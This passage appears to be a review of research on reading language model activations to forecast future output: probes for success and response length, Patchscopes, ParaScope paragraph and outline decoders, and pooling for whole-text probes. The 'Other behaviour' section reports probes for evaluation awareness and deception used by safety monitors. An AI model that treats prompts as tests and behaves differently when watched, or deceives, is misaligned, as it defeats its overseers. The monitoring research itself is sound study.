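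If difficulty explains the contrast, success should be harder to predict from the prompt when a model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using activations from the last few tokens before the response, which mark the start of the model's turn. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems, AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

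A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may have remained after the fall in a form that a linear probe could not read. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues used a different set of problems and predicted the share of attempts that succeed, the nonlinear network did worse than the linear probe at every setting.

Their results also help interpret "answer confidence". On problems from a school mathematics competition, the probes predicted how hard students find each problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). Dong and colleagues' probes may therefore have relied partly on general difficulty, which is a property of the question, not the coming response. But difficulty was not the only signal available, because the probes for GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted its failures better than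 the students' difficulty ratings did.

### How long will the response be?

Dong and colleagues found strong correlations for response length and the number of reasoning steps. Xu and colleagues found that predictions from the start of the chain of thought were unreliable on most tasks. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where the model works through its input item by item. Longer inputs produce longer chains on these tasks, so a probe can do well using only the length of the prompt. Predictions were poor on Cycle, where the length of the chain depends on the distance between two points, which cannot be determined without tracing the route.

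The instructions in UltraChat may offer similar shortcuts, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer response than a request for a date. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how well such prompt features predict the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K problems. Guessing the same length every time gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A predictor that used only the words and length of the prompt reduced this to 50.5, and a linear probe on the last prompt activation reduced it to 42.3. The text-only predictor thus achieved about half of the probe's improvement.

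Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because Merzouk and colleagues sampled the model's tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, so the same prompt could produce responses of different lengths. When they drew ten responses to each prompt, a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. No predictor that sees only the prompt could do much better. The probe's error was 69% of the way from the constant guess's error to this limit.

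The probe also beat the constant guess in all the other reported combinations, 20 in total from three models and seven datasets. On ordinary language, its error was 57% to 88% of the baseline's. Activations at the end of the prompt therefore contain some information about length, but far from enough to predict it exactly. This partly reconciles Dong and colleagues' strong correlations with Xu and colleagues' view that models have no precise idea of the length. UltraChat's mix of many kinds of request probably also matters. The true lengths vary widely, and a probe can achieve a high correlation by telling the kinds apart, which it cannot do within a single uniform task.

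The results on maths problems still conflict. Dong and colleagues found that the number of steps was predictable on GSM8K and MATH, and Merzouk and colleagues found the same for length. Xu and colleagues also tested both datasets but reported unreliable predictions, listing only Parity and Subsum as exceptions. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because Merzouk and colleagues' probe also beat the constant guess for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, with an error of 49.5 tokens against 69.9. The kind of response is a more likely explanation. Little unexpected can happen in a response of up to eight numbered steps, but a long chain of thought can include mistakes, checks and new attempts that the model could not have predicted.

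Merzouk and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen3-4B. They trained another probe to predict, at every position, how many tokens of the response remained. When the model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without "Wait". The rise is consistent with a response whose length changes as the model corrects itself, but there were only 55 cases, and the probe may just have learned that more text tends to follow that word.

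This probe for remaining tokens transferred less well than Dong and colleagues' results suggest. When Merzouk and colleagues trained it on one natural-language dataset and tested it on another, it beat a constant guess fitted to the new dataset in 29 of 44 cases. After training on artificial counting tasks, it did so in only 2 of 28. The results differ partly because Merzouk and colleagues measure error in tokens, while Dong and colleagues use correlation, which can stay high even if every prediction is 200 tokens too low.

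### Planning a length and counting one

A probe that predicts length in the middle of a response can use information about how much the model has already written and how much it is going to write. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, separate the two by probing the first and last generated tokens. LARFT trains models to follow instructions such as "write 300 words" by rewarding responses close to the requested length and by training the model to count the words in its own earlier responses.

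Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the actual length of the finished response. At the first generated token, the model can't have counted the response's length yet, so a successful prediction must come from the prompt or from a plan. The correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, where the whole response is in view and the probe needs only a count, the correlation was already high at layer 2. This difference suggests that the two probes use different information and that counting the length takes much less processing than anticipating it.

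It is less clear that the first-token probe reads a plan. Zhang and colleagues took their 100 prompts from a benchmark in which every prompt states a target length, between 128 and 512 words in this sample. If the model follows that instruction even roughly, the stated length predicts the response length, and the probe only has to recover the stated length from the activations. The correlation was highest after LARFT training, which they take as a sign of better planning. But the correlation would also rise if the model followed the stated lengths more closely, even if its activations had not changed. Prompts without a stated length would make a better test, as would a comparison with a predictor that uses only the stated length.

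A separate experiment suggests that counting words and following length instructions are distinct abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained four models only to count words in finished text, the models' ability to follow length instructions barely changed. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 40.9 to 40.7. Counting practice did help when combined with reinforcement learning, raising scores by an average of 3.93 points over reinforcement learning alone.

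### Probes and the model's own estimates

Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. They compared each estimate with the length of the response the model had given in an earlier run without this request. The rank correlation was close to zero in base models and only slightly higher in most instruction-tuned models, far below what the probes achieved. They conclude that the activations encode more about the coming response than the model can report.

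However, the probes had an advantage because Dong and colleagues trained them on many examples of the same model's true response lengths, while the model had to estimate its token count without feedback on earlier estimates. People who have never timed themselves may similarly be poor at predicting how many seconds a familiar task will take. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, so the activations differed between the two runs. A fairer comparison would train the model to estimate length on the same examples as the probes.

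*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports a similar gap in judging whether a proposed answer to a planning problem is valid. A linear probe was right 66% of the time and the model's own verdict 50% of the time. Only the probe was right in 32% of cases, which means that only the model was right in about 16%, so the probe was not just a more accurate reading of the same judgement. These tests concern an answer that already exists, and show only that probes and reports can differ on properties other than length.

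### Other behaviour

Researchers who monitor models for safety would also like to predict less tangible behaviour from the prompt, but the results so far are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict, just before a model starts to reason, that its output will contain a marker of evaluation awareness, a sign that the model is treating the prompt as a test. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with chance. Another probe had a median of only 0.485 but reached 0.931 on one benchmark, so it would have looked like a strong predictor if the researchers had used that benchmark alone.

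*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes models that use a language model's activations over the prompt to predict its activations while it writes the answer. Probes for behaviour such as deception, trained on activations from real answers, still pick up a signal when they receive these predicted activations instead. A simpler predictor, used for comparison, predicts the behaviour directly from the prompt activations. The test set has four answers to each prompt, and the simpler predictor has to give all four the same score, even if only one is deceptive.

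The same limit applies to any probe at the end of a prompt when the model samples its tokens. The probe can estimate how often a kind of response will occur, but not which response the model will sample this time. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) draws a related distinction between predicting a property of the current run and predicting how a model would behave over many reruns. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model always choose the most probable token, so each prompt had one response. They suggest that future probes for sampled text could predict an average over, say, ten responses, or the whole distribution of outcomes.

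## How can one activation be decoded into the next paragraph?

A narrow probe can predict whether a response will be long, but only if a researcher chose length as the property to predict. A method has to produce text to show what the next paragraph will cover. A researcher can insert the activation into a language model and have the model generate text, or train a map from the activation to a vector that a separate decoder turns into text. Pochinkov and colleagues tried both methods on the same model.

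### Moving an activation into another prompt

Researchers mostly use activation patching to find out which parts of a model affect its output, but Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use it to read activations. They patch an activation into a prompt that encourages the model to put the activation's content into words. For example, to read the activation at the word "CEO", they use a second prompt made of repeated words, like "red → red; seven → seven; ?". They replace the activation at the question mark with the one from "CEO" and let the model continue. If it writes "CEO", the activation contained enough information to identify the word.

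In general, the researcher takes the activation h(ℓ, i) from layer ℓ and position i of a source prompt. They then choose a target prompt, a position i\* and layer ℓ\* in it, and a function f, and set

h(ℓ\*, i\*) in the target run ← f(h(ℓ, i)) from the source run.

In the simplest case, f leaves the activation unchanged. The target model can differ from the source model, and f may then be a learned map between the two models' vectors. The patching methods in Future Lens fit this scheme too.

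Patchscopes can return answers that nobody listed in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe each one. The descriptions from early layers referred to Great Britain, those from later layers to the Great Depression, and those from still later layers to Alexander. A probe could have shown this progression only if its designer had included all three as possible answers.

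However, the target model keeps computing after the patch and can add its own information. If the activation identifies only Alexander, the model can still describe his conquests using what it learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of this later computation, not that the activation stores all of it. But as in Future Lens, anything specific to the original text must have come through the activation.

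### A paragraph break in an empty prompt

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, used this approach to look for the content of a whole paragraph. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model from Google, to write about one topic and then another, with a blank line between the two. They saved the activations at the blank line from every layer and inserted them at the blank line of a prompt that otherwise contained only the start-of-text marker. The model then wrote a paragraph continuing from that blank line.

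Across 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics, paragraphs generated with the transplant had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the original second paragraphs, compared with 0.03 for paragraphs generated from the same empty prompt without it. This comparison favours the transplant because the final-layer activation determines the probabilities for the next token. Transplanting it effectively supplies the start of the paragraph, and a paragraph about renewable energy may well start with "Renewable".

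Pochinkov and colleagues therefore added a baseline in which they put the first one or two tokens of the true paragraph into an otherwise empty prompt. The average similarity was 0.38 with one token and 0.70 with two. The transplant did only slightly better than the two-token baseline. They conclude that most of the information in the activation also appears in the first two tokens of the paragraph.

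In informal tests with more complex topics, the blank line also contained only part of the topic, though Pochinkov and colleagues tried only dozens of examples. When the second topic was alternative energy storage, the transplants produced text about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power, but not about storage. When it was recent findings in astrophysics, they produced text about artificial intelligence.

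The prompt also named both topics, so information carried over from the instruction could explain the result. Pochinkov and colleagues recognize that it is hard to separate carried-over information from what a model has computed by the start of a paragraph. Their next paper, *Parascopes*, uses more varied text but still has this problem.

### Continuation ParaScope

The first ParaScope is nearly the same transplant, applied to Llama 3.2 3B:

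1. Let the model write a full response to a prompt, and save the residual stream at every layer for each blank line between paragraphs.
2. Run the same model on an empty prompt that contains only the opening marker and a blank line.
3. At every layer, replace the activation at that blank line with the saved one.
4. Let the model generate up to 128 tokens, and compare them with the paragraph that followed the blank line in the original response.

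Transplanting the activation needs no training. When the model writes the second and later tokens, attention can fetch information from the transplanted activation, as it would have in the original response. But the rest of that response is missing, so the model can't use the title or the previous paragraph to decide what comes next, even if it normally relies on them.

Transplanting the activation changes what the model writes when given an empty prompt, but this does not show whether the model uses the same information when it has the full text.

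### SONAR and the autoencoder map

The second ParaScope uses SONAR, a text autoencoder that Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built for translation. Its encoder reads a sentence in any of 200 languages and averages the sentence's token vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder receives only this vector and writes the sentence in the language the user selects.

The vector preserves a lot of detail. Duquenne and colleagues encoded a 36-word sentence about a professor of medicine in Halifax, Nova Scotia, as a vector and then decoded it. All the names and titles of organizations were unchanged, and only a few other words differed, such as "warned" for "cautioned" and "early stages" for "early days". But they point out that a decoder can fill in missing information from its general knowledge of language, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the vector contained every detail.

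SONAR's training favours meaning over exact wording. When Duquenne and colleagues gave plain copying as much weight as translation, the reconstruction score, which measures overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28.6 to 94.6. But errors in matching sentences with their translations also rose, from 1.3% to 15.9%. In the final version, they gave small weights to reconstructing corrupted sentences and to keeping translations close together. Favouring meaning probably helps a ParaScope, because a map that gets the meaning roughly right should land near the correct vector even if it can't predict the words.

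Pochinkov and colleagues call their second method TAE ParaScope, after "text autoencoder". It works as follows:

1. At a blank line, collect the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each of the last 12 layers. This gives 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each.
2. Standardize each number by subtracting its average over about 100,000 blank lines and dividing by its standard deviation. Join the results into one long vector x.
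3. Encode the paragraph that followed with SONAR to obtain the target vector.
4. Train a matrix W and a vector b so that Wx + b comes as close as possible to the target over 100,000 examples.
5. For a new blank line, calculate Wx + b and let SONAR's decoder turn the result into text.

The input x has 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 numbers. W has one weight for each pair of input and output numbers, which makes 73,728 × 1,024 = 75,497,472 weights, and b adds 1,024 more parameters, for a total of about 75.5 million. Training has to set 73,728 weights for each output number from only 100,000 examples, so the map could in principle memorize much of its training data.

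The map seems to have memorized little of its training data. Pochinkov reports that an earlier version with a slightly smaller input had a mean squared error of 0.750 on the training examples and only slightly more, 0.784, on new ones. If the target numbers were standardized like the inputs, always guessing the average vector would give an error of 1, so the map would have accounted for only about 22% of the variation between new paragraphs.

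Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a network with hidden layers of 8,192 units in place of the linear map, but the results were no better. The map's linearity therefore doesn't seem to be the main limit, although both versions had the same training data and target.

### One paragraph through both methods

In one of Pochinkov and colleagues' randomly picked examples, Llama has reached a blank line in a text about migraine. The next paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step" and says that readers who deal with their triggers will have fewer and milder attacks.

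Continuation ParaScope inserts the activations from this blank line into the empty prompt. The first generated word, "Understanding", matches the original, as expected when the final layer is transplanted, but the rest of the paragraph is about the importance of sleep. It gives advice on a regular schedule and a suitable bedroom, and ends with encouragement to take the first step. The output keeps the original's general form and the broad subject of health advice, but loses the specific topic of migraine.

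The autoencoder map turns the layer outputs from the same blank line into a SONAR vector. SONAR's decoder writes that understanding "migraine disorders" is a key to managing and preventing symptoms, then repeats this advice twice in slightly different words. The decoded text matches the original's subject and part of its purpose, but it never mentions triggers, which were the point of the original.

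The errors are different in another example, where the original paragraph describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne and added a 35th anniversary that the original doesn't mention. Continuation ParaScope produced a template with placeholders for the conference's year, location and field. The map's version seems more informative, but a reader without the original could not have known that it had the topic right and the location wrong.

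### The text and the baselines

Pochinkov and colleagues needed paragraphs that Llama 3.2 3B was likely to write. In human-written text, the activation at a blank line might be a good guide to what Llama would have written next but not to what the human wrote. They therefore had Gemma 2 27B turn passages from educational web pages into writing prompts, each with a document type, a title, a few topics and an approximate length. Llama responded to a million of these prompts, producing about ten million paragraphs.

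They compared the ParaScopes with four kinds of text:

- The blank baseline is what the model writes from the empty prompt without a transplant.
- The cheat-k baseline is what it writes when the empty prompt also contains the first k tokens of the true paragraph, with k set to 1, 5 or 10.
- Regeneration gives the model the full original context and lets it write the paragraph again. The result differs from the original because the model samples its tokens.
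- Auto-decoding passes the true paragraph through SONAR's encoder and decoder. It shows the best result that a perfect map could achieve.

None of these is a predictor trained on the visible text alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the map's success requires access to activations.

The auto-decoded paragraphs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the originals. SONAR was designed for sentences, but it loses little on paragraphs of this kind. The table gives the other main results. Its last two columns are GPT-4o-mini's grades for each text against the original.

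| Text | Mean cosine similarity | Related subject or better | Moderate detail or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Cheat-5 | 0.50 | 55% | 17% |
| Autoencoder map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Both methods scored much higher on cosine similarity than the blank prompt and much lower than regeneration, and cheat-5 scored between the two methods. The order was the same on two other measures. A different embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, gave 0.33 for continuation, 0.44 for cheat-5 and 0.51 for the map. BLEURT, a trained measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning, gave 0.364, 0.396 and 0.404, so the map's lead over cheat-5 almost disappears on that measure.

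The 2024 experiment also used all-mpnet-base-v2, and its transplant scored 0.79, compared with 0.33 here. Gemma's larger size may explain part of the gap, but the 2024 paragraphs were also much easier to guess. Two tokens gave a similarity of 0.70 in that experiment, while five tokens gave only 0.44 in this one. The 0.33 score is the better guide to how the method works on varied text.

### Subject and detail

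GPT-4o-mini followed a written scale. For subject, 0 means unrelated, 1 a vaguely similar field such as biology and physics, 2 a related domain such as history and archaeology, 3 the same subject, and 4 exactly the same focus. The table counts scores of 2 or more. For detail, 1 means the texts share basic details without specifics, 2 that they share details with some supporting facts, and 3 that precise or technical details match. Pochinkov adjusted the grading procedure until its scores mostly agreed with human intuition, but did not systematically compare them with scores from human graders.

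The two methods were close at the lowest level of detail, with 57% for the map and 52% for continuation. The map did better on subject matter, while continuation did better on specific details. In an earlier report on these experiments, Pochinkov writes that 53% of the texts from continuation were at least mostly coherent, compared with 2% from the map and 81% from regeneration.

The map also beat cheat-10 on subject, by 76% to 51%, but this comparison needs some caution. Cheat-5 scored 55% in the earlier report, so revealing ten tokens apparently gave a worse result than revealing five. The two baselines used different sets of paragraphs, which may explain this. Pochinkov and colleagues dropped a paragraph from a baseline if the revealed tokens made up more than half of it, so cheat-10 included only paragraphs of at least 20 tokens.

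### Why the two methods fail differently

The map's training rewards vague predictions. Suppose activations at a blank line show that the next paragraph will be about migraine. Half of such paragraphs discuss stress, with a SONAR vector of (1, 0), and half discuss food, with a vector of (0, 1). If the map always predicts (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 1. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5), the error is always 0.5. Training therefore pushes it towards the average, even though no real paragraph has that vector. The average preserves the shared topic, migraine, but not whether the paragraph discusses stress or food.

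SONAR's decoder then has to produce text from a vector unlike those it usually receives, which probably explains the repetition. A paragraph that repeats one sentence can't match many details, even if the map predicted the vector fairly well. The 3% score for moderate detail therefore depends on the quality of the decoded text as well as the information in the activation.

Pochinkov suggests training the map on the decoder's output text instead of on the vector. *SONAR-LLM* describes a text generator that already learns this way. The generator predicts SONAR vectors, but its training error depends on the probability that the frozen SONAR decoder assigns to the correct tokens. Training the map this way would penalize vectors that decode into nonsense. It might also make the map better at producing plausible paragraphs with made-up details, which would make it harder to tell which details came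 from the activation.

Continuation ParaScope has the opposite problem. Llama writes the text, so the result is usually fluent, but only one transplanted activation keeps it on topic. Each token Llama writes adds to the context for the next one. Once it has written "Understanding the importance of sleep", those words point strongly towards sleep, and the transplanted activation has to compete with them. If the early words are on topic, the same process helps, because Llama then adds details that it would often have included in the original. This fits Pochinkov and colleagues' observation that continuation tends either to miss the subject completely or to be quite accurate.

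The higher score for detail is therefore weak evidence that the details were in the activation. Cheat-5 reached moderate detail in 17% of cases without any transplanted activation, and Continuation did no better, at 15%. So Llama can reproduce some details from the right opening words alone, because of how it tends to write.

The methods succeed on partly different paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.43 between the two methods' scores. Ignoring ties, the methods agree on which of two paragraphs they decode better for about 72% of pairs. The linear map and the larger network agree on 91% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.82. A monitor that ran both ParaScopes might therefore recover more than either does alone, though Pochinkov and colleagues did not test this.

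### What "five tokens" measures

Pochinkov and colleagues summarize their results as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. The cheat-5 comparison shows that an activation and the paragraph's first five tokens allow about equally good guesses at the whole paragraph. This measures how much information the activation holds about the paragraph, so it doesn't show that the model plans five tokens ahead.

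A paragraph's opening words and an activation can contain different information. The words "Understanding your migraine triggers is" give the opening exactly and make the rest of the paragraph easier to guess. An activation that contained only the subject "managing migraine" might be decoded into a paragraph equally similar to the original. It would not be enough to predict the fifth token, but it would help predict words a hundred tokens later. Measuring how far ahead an activation carries information would require a separate test at each distance, as in Future Lens.

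The first five tokens also reveal much more about some paragraphs than others. In Pochinkov's example, a bold title reads "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". Its first five tokens, the formatting mark and "Simple Recipe for an", show that a recipe follows but not what it is for. A paragraph that opens with "In conclusion, the concept of" reveals even less, while one that opens with the name of its subject may reveal almost everything. The average of 0.50 includes all these cases.

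The scale also levels off at about 20 tokens. With ten tokens, the model could already produce paragraphs very similar to the originals, and after 20, adding more made no substantial difference, even up to 100. An activation that contained a much more complete plan could therefore look equivalent to 20 tokens.

Pochinkov and colleagues also mention that embedding models give extra weight to the first few tokens when comparing texts. If the scored text includes the revealed tokens, the cheat baselines gain from starting with the right words, which makes the ParaScopes look worse by comparison. Continuation ParaScope probably benefits too, though less, because the transplanted final layer gives it a good chance of starting with the right word. The map benefits only if its SONAR vector preserves the opening. This bias could have made the map look worse than it is relative to cheat-5, but nobody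 has measured by how much.

### Which layers matter?

Pochinkov and colleagues used Continuation ParaScope on Gemma 2 9B to find out which layers supply the information. Gemma wrote a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers saved the activations at the blank line from each run, then inserted a combination into an empty prompt, with the lower layers from one run and the higher layers from the other. With a switch at layer 30, for example, layers 1 to 30 came from the kidney run and layers 31 to 42 from the truck run. They varied the switch layer, tried both orders, and measured which topic the resulting text resembled.

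Moving the switch through the first 25 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35, the change was 0.15 to 0.25. The similarity jumped by about another 0.1 at the last layer, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to the first token. This makes sense because a final-layer activation can affect the rest of the paragraph only through the token it makes the model write.

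Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that information relevant to the next paragraph is concentrated at 60% to 80% of the model's depth. This is somewhat deeper than the middle-layer peak that earlier researchers found for individual tokens in GPT-J, though the models and methods differ. The result is plausible, but it rests on one pair of prompts. The number of samples is also uncertain, since the paper mentions both 100 and 64 per condition.

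They also compared only the best-matching continuations with each topic, because single outputs varied a lot. This is a reasonable way to test whether the activations contain the information at all, but the scores describe the model's best attempts rather than its usual output.

The autoencoder map offers weak support from a different model. It uses only the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers, and Pochinkov found in an earlier version that leaving out the first half of the layers made almost no difference. The early layers could still contain information about the next paragraph, because the later layers may repeat it.

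### When does the information appear?

In a second test, Pochinkov and colleagues applied Continuation ParaScope at positions from ten tokens before the blank line to ten tokens after it, using 20 pairs of topics. They generated 64 continuations at each position and compared them with the original paragraphs. They again used Gemma, because Llama combines a full stop and a following blank line into one token and they wanted to examine the two separately.

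The average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line, and 0.65 after it. In one example, Gemma wrote about blockchain and then about ancient Mayan architecture. Continuations from before the blank line had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the architecture paragraph, and this rose to between 0.50 and 0.60 at the blank line. The further rise after the blank line is weak evidence of planning, since by then the model had written the first words about architecture.

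Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that Gemma is relatively myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches the break. But the low similarity before the break may result from the method. An activation from the middle of a sentence contains a lot of information about how to finish that sentence, so a model that continues from it will tend to keep writing about blockchain, even if the activation also contains something about Mayan architecture. A linear map trained to predict the second paragraph from tokens in the first would be a better test.

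Embedding models give more weight to the start of a text, which probably exaggerates the contrast as well. A continuation from the blank line starts at the same point as the second paragraph, so their openings are comparable. A continuation from an earlier token starts in the middle of the first paragraph, and a mention of the second topic near the end of that continuation would count for less.

Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced one token near the break with an extra blank line and decoded the activation there. Five tokens before the real break, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, far above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. The model could therefore have started on the second topic early if a paragraph break had come there. The topic was in the prompt, and attention could fetch it from there. A model with access to its instructions has little need to keep the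 next topic in every token's activation.

An extra blank line five tokens into the second paragraph gave only 0.31, perhaps because the model treated that paragraph as finished. The effect also varied greatly between tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a blank line triggers a plan in some cases but not in general.

One result gives an idea of how noisy these tests are. Replacing the original blank line with another blank line changes nothing, so the similarity should have stayed at 0.48, but it was 0.62. That difference of 0.14 makes the finer comparisons unreliable, though the rise from 0.12 to 0.48 at the break is more than twice as large.

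### Other models

The main ParaScope scores all come from Llama 3.2 3B, which is much smaller than current leading models. No independent replication or test on a much larger model appears to have been published. *SONAR SAEs* (Pochinkov and Darmawan, 2026) continues the work by studying what the numbers in a text autoencoder's vectors represent. This could help show which parts of a paragraph's meaning a map gets right, but it doesn't test the ParaScope results.

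The closest evidence on how model size affects planning concerns single words. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) found that planning increases with size in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that plan have internal features for an upcoming word such as "accountant", and these features make them write "an" instead of "a" before it. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. Planning of a paragraph's content could follow a different pattern, because a model can have information about a topic before it has settled on any of the words.

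## How can a probe cover a whole document?

The ParaScopes read activations at one blank line and predict one paragraph. To cover a whole document, a researcher can either take the activations at a single early position and try to decode everything that follows, or combine activations from throughout the text into one result. Only the first method can reveal a plan before the model starts writing. The second mostly classifies text that the model has already processed, but researchers have tested it much more thoroughly, including in commercial products.

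### Decoding an outline from the end of the prompt

Pochinkov and colleagues turned their autoencoder map into an outline decoder by giving it a different target:

1. Take the responses that Llama 3.2 3B wrote to the prompts in the paragraph experiments.
2. Have a Llama model with 70 billion parameters summarize each response as an outline of at most five numbered points, each with up to two short subpoints.
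3. Encode the outline with SONAR as a single vector.
4. Train a linear map to predict this vector from the activations at the newline after the prompt, before Llama has written anything.
5. For a new prompt, let SONAR's decoder turn the predicted vector into text.

GPT-4o-mini then graded the decoded outlines against the originals. It rated 61% as at least a minor match in subject and 54% as at least a moderate match. Only 24% shared even minimal detail, which requires just one common concept, compared with 57% for the paragraph map.

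The printed examples illustrate these scores. One response about rising college costs discussed types of student loan and the consequences of debt. Its decoded outline started with "1st Grade School Expenditure", moved on to financial liabilities, and then repeated "Increased Expenditure" more than ten times. For a response about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded outline described the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs". The decoder did better on a text about waterfowl in the Pacific Flyway, a migration route. It produced points about Pacific waterfowl, declining habitats and conservation, but named none of the species whose numbers the original compared.

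As with paragraphs, getting the document's subject right is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompt already gives the title and some of the topics. Training the same map on a SONAR vector of the prompt's text, instead of on activations, would show how much of the match the prompt alone explains. Pochinkov and colleagues don't report this text-only baseline for outlines.

### Why might the outline decoder do so poorly?

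Pochinkov and colleagues say the result may be weak because Llama 3.2 3B doesn't plan at the scale of an outline, or because a linear map can't decode the plan. They think the first explanation is favoured by their other experiments, in which continuations from just before a paragraph break rarely resembled the next paragraph. But those experiments used a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and a different decoder, and they read positions in the middle of a text. A model could have an outline at the end of the prompt without repeating it in the activation of every later token.

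The decoder's own errors also make it hard to conclude that there was no plan. In 39% of cases, its output lacked even a minor match in subject, although the prompt stated the subject. Llama presumably wrote about that subject, so it had the information somewhere and the decoder failed to recover it. If the decoder also fails to recover the fourth point of an outline, that is weak evidence that the model hadn't planned it.

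It would still not be surprising if Llama had no outline, since it can write a well-organized article one section at a time by looking up the topics in the prompt as it goes.

If a plan exists, it may be spread over many tokens. The activations over the title could contain the subject, those over the list of topics could contain the sections, and the model could use attention to retrieve this information at later tokens. The map reads only the newline, so it would miss anything the model had not copied there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about later steps of a route in codes that summarized the activations over the whole prompt, which is a reason to try the same with outlines. A decoder with its own attention could read every prompt token and learn which ones are useful.

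A non-linear encoding seems less likely, because a network with a hidden layer did no better on paragraphs than the linear map. But Pochinkov and colleagues don't report the same comparison for outlines, and a model could store the order of several sections in a more complicated form than it uses for the subject of one paragraph.

Finally, a single SONAR vector may be too small to hold an outline, or poorly suited to one. SONAR encodes and decodes paragraphs well, but an outline is a list of up to fifteen short phrases with no grammar to connect them. The numbering in one decoded outline reaches 5 and then restarts at 3. This could mean that SONAR handles lists badly, or that the map predicted an average of many possible outlines, as it seems to do with paragraphs. Encoding and decoding the real outlines without the map would show how much information SONAR loses. Predicting a separate vector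 for each point would remove the need to fit a whole outline into one vector, and would show whether the first point is easier to decode than the last.

The reference scores don't settle the question either, because they come from outlines that another model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote after seeing both the prompt and the finished response. They measure how well two summaries of the same text agree, and no decoder could reach that level of agreement before the text exists. Having Llama answer each prompt twice and comparing the outlines of the two answers would give a fairer upper limit.

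Of these explanations, the evidence best supports a poor readout, because the decoder loses information that the model must have had. It is still unclear whether the model also had a plan that the decoder failed to recover.

### Combining scores from many tokens

A probe that reads a whole text has to turn many activations into one score, which researchers call pooling. Let hⱼ be the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, and let sⱼ = w·hⱼ be the score that a linear probe gives it. The main options are:

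- **Mean:** S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.
- **Maximum:** S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).
- **Rolling window:** S = the largest value of (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₜ₋₁) / t over all starting positions i, where t is the window's length.
- **Attention:** S = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)].

In attention pooling, training adjusts a second vector, q, which determines each token's weight, aⱼ. The weights add up to 1. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation.

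Suppose one important token in a text scores 10 and every other token scores 0. For attention pooling, suppose q·hⱼ is 5 at the important token and 0 elsewhere, so the important token gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of any other. The table compares a text of 20 tokens with one of 10,000.

| Pooling | 20 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 1 | 1 |
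| Attention | 8.9 | 0.15 |

The important token has almost no effect on the mean of the long text. Attention pooling works well on the short text, where that token gets 89% of the total weight. In the long text its share falls to 1.5%, because the small weights on the other 9,999 tokens add up to far more than its own large weight.

Lowering the threshold for long texts would not make the mean reliable, because the scores of ordinary tokens vary. If they vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is ten times the 0.001 that the important token contributes.

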